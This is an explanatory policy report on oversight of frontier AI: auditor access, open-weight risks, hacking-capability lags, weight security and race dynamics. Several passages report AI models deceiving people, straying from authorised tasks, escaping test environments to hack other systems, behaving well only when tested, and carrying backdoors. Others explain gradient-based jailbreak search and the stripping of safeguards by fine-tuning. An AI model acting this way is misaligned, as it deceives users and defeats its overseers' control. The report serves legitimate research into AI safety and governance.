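The clearest recent case of a frontier release being stopped predates those agreements. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and OpenAI shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

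The decision counts against the idea that companies always give in to commercial pressure, since OpenAI gave up a planned product while Anthropic was taking its customers. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders know that one model failed, but they can't tell whether another failed by a smaller margin and still went on sale. They also can't tell whether a company with less money, or one closer to losing its lead, would have made the same choice.

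A company that doesn't release a model to customers still has its weights. Brinsa notes that METR found it useful to record when each Anthropic model became available to most employees, because a model can be in use inside a company long before outsiders hear of it.

### What governments can see and stop

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has staff who can attempt attacks that most evaluators cannot. On December 1, 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

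In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. This confirmation is useful because the institute has no product to sell. But the institute published after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, and it is not a regulator, so it could not have ordered OpenAI to wait.

On September 29, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards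 are set. The companies also choose their own auditors, and because the commitments are voluntary, there is no penalty for breaking them.

In June, officials in Washington forced Fable 5 offline after a report from Amazon, showing that they can stop a model. But neither the public nor Anthropic's customers could examine the evidence for that decision.

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). Anthropic's revenue had reached a pace of $65 billion a year in August, and 3 percent of that is nearly $2 billion. For a start-up or any other company with turnover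 below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act. If they are right, the Commission can act on a model that a company sells in Europe, but may struggle to act on what the company does with it beforehand, when some of the worst accidents could happen. Even a successful investigation would not let the Commission switch off a model that a company runs in a Californian data centre for its own staff.

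### What an auditor can do with the weights

Unlike everyone described so far, a person who downloads an open-weight model doesn't depend on a company or a law for access. How useful this is depends on what they can learn from the weights that they couldn't learn from a paid service.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits are much more thorough when auditors have "white-box" access to a model rather than only "black-box" access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and change the model's weights, and follow the calculations that lead to an answer.

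Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a string of 20 tokens could make a model ignore its safeguards. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one token in the string. An auditor who can only query the model through a service has to try these changes one by one. An auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates in a single pass how much each change would help, and then try only the most promising ones. A search that finds nothing is therefore much better evidence of safety if the auditor had the weights.

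Fine-tuning can help show whether a model that fails a chemistry test lacks the knowledge or has learned not to show it. If a short round of further training on similar questions raises its score sharply, the model probably had the knowledge already. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which training data to accept.

Auditors can also look at activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. If a pattern appears in them whenever the model treats a conversation as a test, auditors can suppress that pattern and see whether the model behaves worse. This might expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, which auditors may never discover from its answers alone.

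None of these methods requires a developer to publish its weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies could give auditors such access on their own premises or through a secure interface, backed by contracts. They also want auditors to see documents, training data and the results of internal tests. A few trusted auditors with all this access could learn more about a closed model than the public can learn about Kimi K3.

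So far, outside assessors and users of open weights have had different kinds of access. METR's team studied Anthropic's training records and talked to the people who made the models, but did not run the unreleased models for its November assessment. Anyone with enough chips can run K3, alter it and look inside it, but outsiders have not seen Moonshot's records, which remain in Beijing.

Published weights also let other people repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require the weights, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let testers attack a model with the same public tools a real attacker would use.

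### What outsiders have found in open models

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. An open Qwen model trained the same way did this too, but less often.

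Researchers could use the service to see what had happened, but not to find out why. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found a consistent difference between the model's activations when it gave harmful answers and when it gave harmless ones. Removing that difference from the model's calculations stopped most of the bad behaviour. The same correction worked on versions of the model that had begun misbehaving after training on other data. OpenAI's researchers did comparable work on GPT-4o, but outsiders could not because they didn't have its weights.

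Open weights also let outsiders test a model apart from the service around it. In 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 by running the published weights itself, so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. Serious security flaws appeared in 19 percent of the code R1 wrote when the prompt had no political context, and in about 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A customer in Tibet would have had no reason to suspect this. Anthropic's hidden limit on Fable was similar, but the public learned about it because Anthropic disclosed it.

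CrowdStrike could not say whether the effect was intentional. It may have been an accidental result of training R1 to follow Chinese content rules. Deliberate sabotage might be easier to find if a particular phrase triggers it. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for such phrases by extracting text the model has memorised and examining how the model processes suspicious phrases. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a service. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

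Studying open models also trains people who later examine closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says the release of R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible, and cites work by Goodfire as an example. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors.

A finding about R1 or Qwen gives researchers a reason to look for the same thing in Claude or GPT, but doesn't show that it is there. The leading companies' models differ in size, training data and safeguards, and the newest ones may behave in ways that no open model yet does. Until open models catch up with those, outsiders who rely on open weights are studying models comparable to the previous frontier.

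Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it. In April 2025, people outside OpenAI noticed that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage some to harm themselves. They found this without access to the weights, which would have made the model easier to examine, and OpenAI corrected it by returning everyone to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month.

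### Weights without the training data

CrowdStrike might have been able to explain R1's behaviour if DeepSeek had published the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded open-weight models without this disclosure more often than models that met the open-source definition.

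Part of the fall probably reflects a change in what people download. In the earlier period, most downloads were of small models that sort or search text, with 217 million parameters on average, often trained on well-known public datasets. Developers of today's large models use far more data, some of it under legal dispute, and have more to lose by describing it. So the trend doesn't show that the same developers became more secretive. But the reason makes little difference to anyone trying to examine a recent model. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the required data information, which suggests that the problem is worse near the frontier.

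Without the training data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the questions, or whether its developer had distilled a competitor's model. They also find it harder to learn which safety methods work. Casper and colleagues describe attempts to keep a model from learning about biological weapons by filtering its training data. Some groups succeeded, one using a filter that took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training, but filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. Developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it, so researchers struggle to explain why the results differ.

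Developers that publish their weights don't seem to be more open about anything else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their data, computing power, models and users.

| Developer | Score | Weights of its main models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed |
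| Google | 41 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open |
| xAI | 14 | Closed |

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The researchers had changed some of their questions and added several less open companies, so developers may not have become that much more secretive in a year. The scores also predate the evaluators' arrival at Anthropic and OpenAI. But they show that Anthropic disclosed more about how it made its models than DeepSeek did, even though DeepSeek published all its weights and Anthropic published none.

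### Whether scrutiny without power is oversight

METR's team inspects Anthropic more closely than any outsider has before, but its work is better described as scrutiny than as oversight. Anthropic can withdraw its permission for the inspection, and METR has no authority behind it that can order the company to change. A bank, by contrast, can't send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings, and the regulator that sent them can order the bank to change.

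Scrutiny can still change what companies do. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update after outsiders criticised it, and METR expected its criticism in May to lead Anthropic to revise a report. In both cases the company agreed to act and gave up little by doing so. It would be harder if an evaluator concluded that a company should hold back its most profitable model and the company disagreed. Under the present agreements, the evaluator could publish that view, possibly with the evidence removed, but the company could still release the model the same day.

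People who download open weights are in a similar position. They are more independent than METR because they can inspect a model without anyone's permission, and no company can cut material from what they publish. But they can't make a developer correct the model, and they learn nothing directly about the models whose weights OpenAI and Anthropic don't release.

The complaint that there is "little oversight" is therefore out of date on inspection, at least at two companies, but it is still largely right about the power to act. The evaluators with the most access have no power to stop what a company does. The European Commission and the US government have some power to intervene, but they have had to rely on what companies disclosed or what a competitor reported. Governments could link inspection to enforcement without requiring anyone to publish weights. A government could give evaluators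 a right of access that companies can't revoke, pay them from public funds, and require a regulator to respond to their findings. Anthropic has said it will propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

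## How much risk open release adds

A regulator with the power to stop releases would still have to decide which ones to stop. It would need to know both whether a model is dangerous and how much risk its open release adds, because someone who wants to do harm already has search engines, textbooks, closed models and last year's open models. This added risk is called marginal risk.

### How to estimate marginal risk

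Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst takes one threat at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Say who would attack whom, and how a model would help.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
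6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

One example is theft through web browsers. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the updated browser reaches its 200 million users, and in the meantime an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. This was possible before AI, but it took expertise few people had, and each attack stopped working once users updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment on the fourth step, in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model Z.ai released in August, produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

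GLM-5.3 seems to add some risk. The main uncertainty is how many thieves lacked only the skill, and how many of those could have got a closed model to do the same work. Browser makers can remove part of the risk. Mozilla, for example, could ship its fixes sooner after publishing them.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps in 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for hacking but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is the clearest case of harm from open weights, and it is already happening. The dispute over frontier models is mostly about hacking and biological weapons, and much of the evidence on those risks comes from tests.

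Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that people can compare estimates of marginal risk only if they agree on what would have happened without the release, and they often can't agree. Risk can also build up unnoticed if each release is compared only with the last open model. For example, if each of ten releases makes an attack 5 percent more likely than it was before, the attack ends up 63 percent more likely than it was at the start.

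### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained a copy of the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from other developers.

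The altered copy did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

Releasing gpt-oss added little risk, largely because people could already download similar models. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already public, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score for human experts.

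OpenAI was testing its own model and wanted to release it, so it had a reason to prefer a reassuring result. But it tested the model after modifying it as an attacker might, which is a harder test than most developers apply. The result does not apply to the much more capable open models of late 2026. It also rests partly on written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be little help to someone working in a laboratory.

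### What novices could do in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, or the internet only. Both groups then attempted real laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to work with a virus.

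The completion rate for the core set of tasks was 5.2 percent among people with AI and 6.6 percent among those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, but even that difference was not quite statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn novices into capable virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

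The trial also gives little evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and might need help only with planning. Models and their users have also had more than a year to improve. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. The model refused none of the risky tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with such a model, which would provide the most useful missing evidence on biology.

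### How far open models trail in hacking

Researchers can measure hacking ability more easily, because a program either breaks into a test system or doesn't. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test to produce its first estimate of the gap, published as *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

One kind of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work a data analyst could manage to work that takes a security expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other kind was a simulated attack on a company network. The main example had about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps.

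GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on the network. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

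In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability, using an index on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) added a comparison on three networks with stronger security.

| Estimate | Open model | Matched the closed frontier of | Lag |
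|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October, index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | June 2026 | About 5 months |

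These lags are somewhat longer than the general lag of about four months. A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind at hacking, as Kimi K3 was. When the British institute and its American counterpart tested K3's cyberattack ability in July, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

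A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, was the first model to finish the 32-step attack and take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. According to AISI, it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months earlier and never finished the attack.

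### When an open model might match GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute's hardest network, called Zero Energy, took five months to build. Unlike earlier networks, it had no weaknesses planted for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median attempt took 15.4 hours, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

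OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra around November 18, 2026. If an open model with similar hacking ability follows four to seven months later, as AISI estimated in July, it will be released for anyone to download between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Epoch AI's estimate puts the release between mid-May and mid-June.

This could easily be wrong, because the lag describes what happened after earlier releases. AISI warned in July that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models had made that spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now reached the level of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, which suggests that open developers can follow a jump. But neither of those models completed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Open developers might take much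 longer than usual to make a jump like that.

They might also choose not to make it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), citing Moonshot's launch post, reports that the company deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. The leading Chinese developers could instead stop publishing their best models.

A match could also come sooner. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra, which came out before GPT-6.2 Astra, would bring the date forward. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models in July, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An attacker would make that effort, and could also train an open model further for hacking.

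As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the test conditions favoured the model, so a match on Zero Energy would not mean that anyone could break into any company. The test had no defenders, whereas a real company may have people watching its network. The model's safeguards were also disabled, but that is realistic for an open model, because an attacker can turn them off. In the security firm Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

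### Whether defenders gain as much in software

Supporters of open weights argue that the same models help people find and fix flaws. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and a model can find 90 of them. If the program's developers use the model to find and repair all 90, an attacker with the same model will find little, because it will miss most of the other ten. But the developers have to act before the attacker does, and users have to install the repairs. An attacker with a better model could still find some of the remaining flaws.

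In spring 2026, Anthropic gave defenders a head start by initially offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was comparably skilled at building attacks. The researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they also wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders, and a US government testing centre separately judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

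Holding Mythos back gave defenders a head start of a few months, which they used well, though it could not have given them years. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had advanced so far that it hardly mattered whether Anthropic held Mythos back. That now looks premature, since Kimi K3 was still far behind a month later.

Such an arrangement disadvantages defenders who are not on the list. Many defenders have found that closed models refuse legitimate security work, and OpenAI responded in August by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). A large bank can pass that vetting, but a small charity with one overworked technician may never apply. An open model could be the best help the charity can get, as it was for Hugging Face during the July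 break-in.

The charity is also likely to be slow in installing updates, and the argument that defenders gain equally is weakest here. Every published repair can show attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, a rush of critical disclosures, including flaws in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, gave security teams so much work that people called it "Black October". Researchers had found the PHP flaws with closed models from OpenAI and Google, so open weights did not cause that part of the rush. But once a repair is public, a cheap open model can help attackers target organisations that haven't installed the repair.

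Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, asked whether he had taken this danger too lightly. He saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term. Software companies that repair flaws quickly may well benefit in the long run. Hospitals and utilities with old equipment are in much more danger, and an open release adds to that danger for as long as their systems stay unpatched.

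### Whether defenders gain as much in biology

Defending against a new disease can take years, as Dario Amodei argued. Even the first Covid vaccine, which was unusually fast, took 326 days to get from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, and health services then had to vaccinate billions of people. AI may speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time, and publishing a model's weights does little to speed those up.

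Attackers also face physical obstacles. The novices in Hong's trial mostly failed even with instructions, and someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would also need materials and equipment. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. This would work whether the attacker got instructions from an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

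In software, open models give defenders real help, and much of the harm from a mistake can be repaired. In biology, open models seem to have added little risk so far, but if that changed, defenders would gain much less from them than in software, and a single mistake could be far worse. A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at finding software flaws but refuse to publish one that could guide a novice through making a virus.

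### What could make open weights safer

That choice would be less stark if developers could publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Since enough further training can undo any safeguard, Casper and colleagues write that the realistic aim is to make such training too slow and expensive for most attackers.

One method is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, removing text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted learning the missing material even when the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens of it, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

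Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well on open models that design proteins, but that further training might undo it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts best when it removes a whole field of science, and works poorly for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. Filters also discard many harmless documents. Filtering may not work at all for hacking, because a model has to recognise security flaws to help people repair them.

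Another method, modular training, lets a model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a marked part of the weights. The developer can keep that part for trusted users and delete it from the version it publishes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used this method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology took seven times as much further training as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. Modular training also worked better than filtering when some of the data was mislabeled, which matters because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Their model was thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, and it is not clear that dangerous knowledge would stay confined in a model as large as K3.

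Researchers have also tried to train finished models so that their safeguards survive tampering. Early results looked promising, but in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined two such methods and found that small changes in the test could make the same safeguard look durable or fail. A developer that relied on a favourable test could release a dangerous model, believing it was safe.

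For the largest models, the cost of the hardware also gives some protection. Tse and colleagues argue that it confines most of the misuse risk to well-funded attackers. But they add that once one person has altered a model, others can download that version. They therefore want developers to set stricter limits for open releases than for closed ones.

### Closed weights can be stolen

All of these comparisons assume that closed weights stay closed. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) of the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defined five security levels, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

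| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
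| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers thought that companies would need years of heavier investment to protect their weights from the most capable states. Some of the measures are simple in principle. For example, a company can limit how fast data leaves its network, which slows theft because frontier weights are large files. K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about two weeks, and the company might notice it in that time. Other measures are harder for a company to accept, such as letting far fewer of its own researchers near the weights.

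A thief would get the model at once instead of waiting four to seven months for an open release, and could take one that the company had judged too dangerous to release. A state that stole it would probably keep it secret. Banks and hospitals would then not face thousands of new attackers, but outside researchers would also have nothing to study. If the thief posted the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA in 2023, the model would be openly released without any preparation.

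How much risk an open release adds depends on the attacker. Publishing a closed model's weights gives nothing new to a foreign intelligence service that already has a copy, but it gives access to a criminal gang that could never have stolen them.

Better hacking models could also make it cheaper to steal model weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into Zero Energy was $168, well within the budget RAND assumed for amateur attackers. AI companies should have much stronger defences than that network, including people watching for intruders, and an amateur can't use Astra with its safeguards off. But if an open model matches Astra in 2027, companies that keep their weights closed will have to protect them from many more people capable of a serious attack.

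## Whether fewer developers would mean a slower and safer race

A company that expects an open model to match its best one within months can't spend long on extra safety work without losing its lead. People who want frontier models in few hands think fewer developers would ease this pressure, because only a small group of companies could agree to slow down together. Each company would want to check that the others were keeping their word, and the number of pairs of rivals grows from six with four companies to 190 with twenty.

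### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

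A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, teams don't care which of them wins, and when *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, differences in skill are large compared with what a team could gain by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), so no team benefits from changing its safety level. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ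 is at least *en*.

With *e* and µ both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. The risk rises to 67 percent with three teams and 80 percent with five. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but it gains just as much from lowering its safety level.

### What the teams know about each other

Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because it can't win otherwise. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

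The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster for a fierce race (*e* = 1, µ = 1) and for a milder one in which skill matters more (*e* = 0.5, µ = 4):

| What each team knows | Fierce, 2 teams | Fierce, 5 teams | Milder, 2 teams | Milder, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

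Five teams are slightly safer than two in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

### Where the result weakens

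Frontier developers know a lot about each other's capabilities, because anyone can test an AI system once it is on sale. In the model, when teams have this knowledge, the risk depends on the gap between first and second place. Extra teams matter only because they make a close second more likely. If *e* is 1, a leader 0.1 ahead of its only rival runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, while a leader 0.5 ahead of the nearest of four rivals runs a 50 percent risk.

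Two or three close rivals can therefore race harder than a larger, more uneven field. Karpf (2026) similarly complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" are racing for customers and investors. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that concentration alone doesn't slow a race, though it doesn't show whether twenty developers would have gone faster still.

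In the model, safety is also purely a handicap. Amodei disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff. He says that when recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If careful companies get better staff, they lose less by being careful. OpenAI promised within about a day to match the access Anthropic gives outside evaluators, which fits his account. But Amodei runs one of the leading companies and has an interest in believing this, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

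Two other assumptions are doubtful. Teams in the model know how safe their AI is, but real developers have trouble measuring this. The model also counts only accidents. A lone developer would look perfectly safe in the model because it has no rival to beat and so no reason to cut corners, but people worried about a coup by insiders would fear this case most.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Frontier company employees described much the same trap in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their July letter to the US government. They wrote that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for the technical and governance tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, not for a pause. The letter now has 1,386 signatures. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

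Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed a way to slow the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was newly concerned because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models became that dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in real systems. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, he thought models were too weak for extra time to help.

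Amodei wanted companies to take long enough to make each model safe, though he did not propose to halt training. Outside evaluators would confirm that the companies had done this. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

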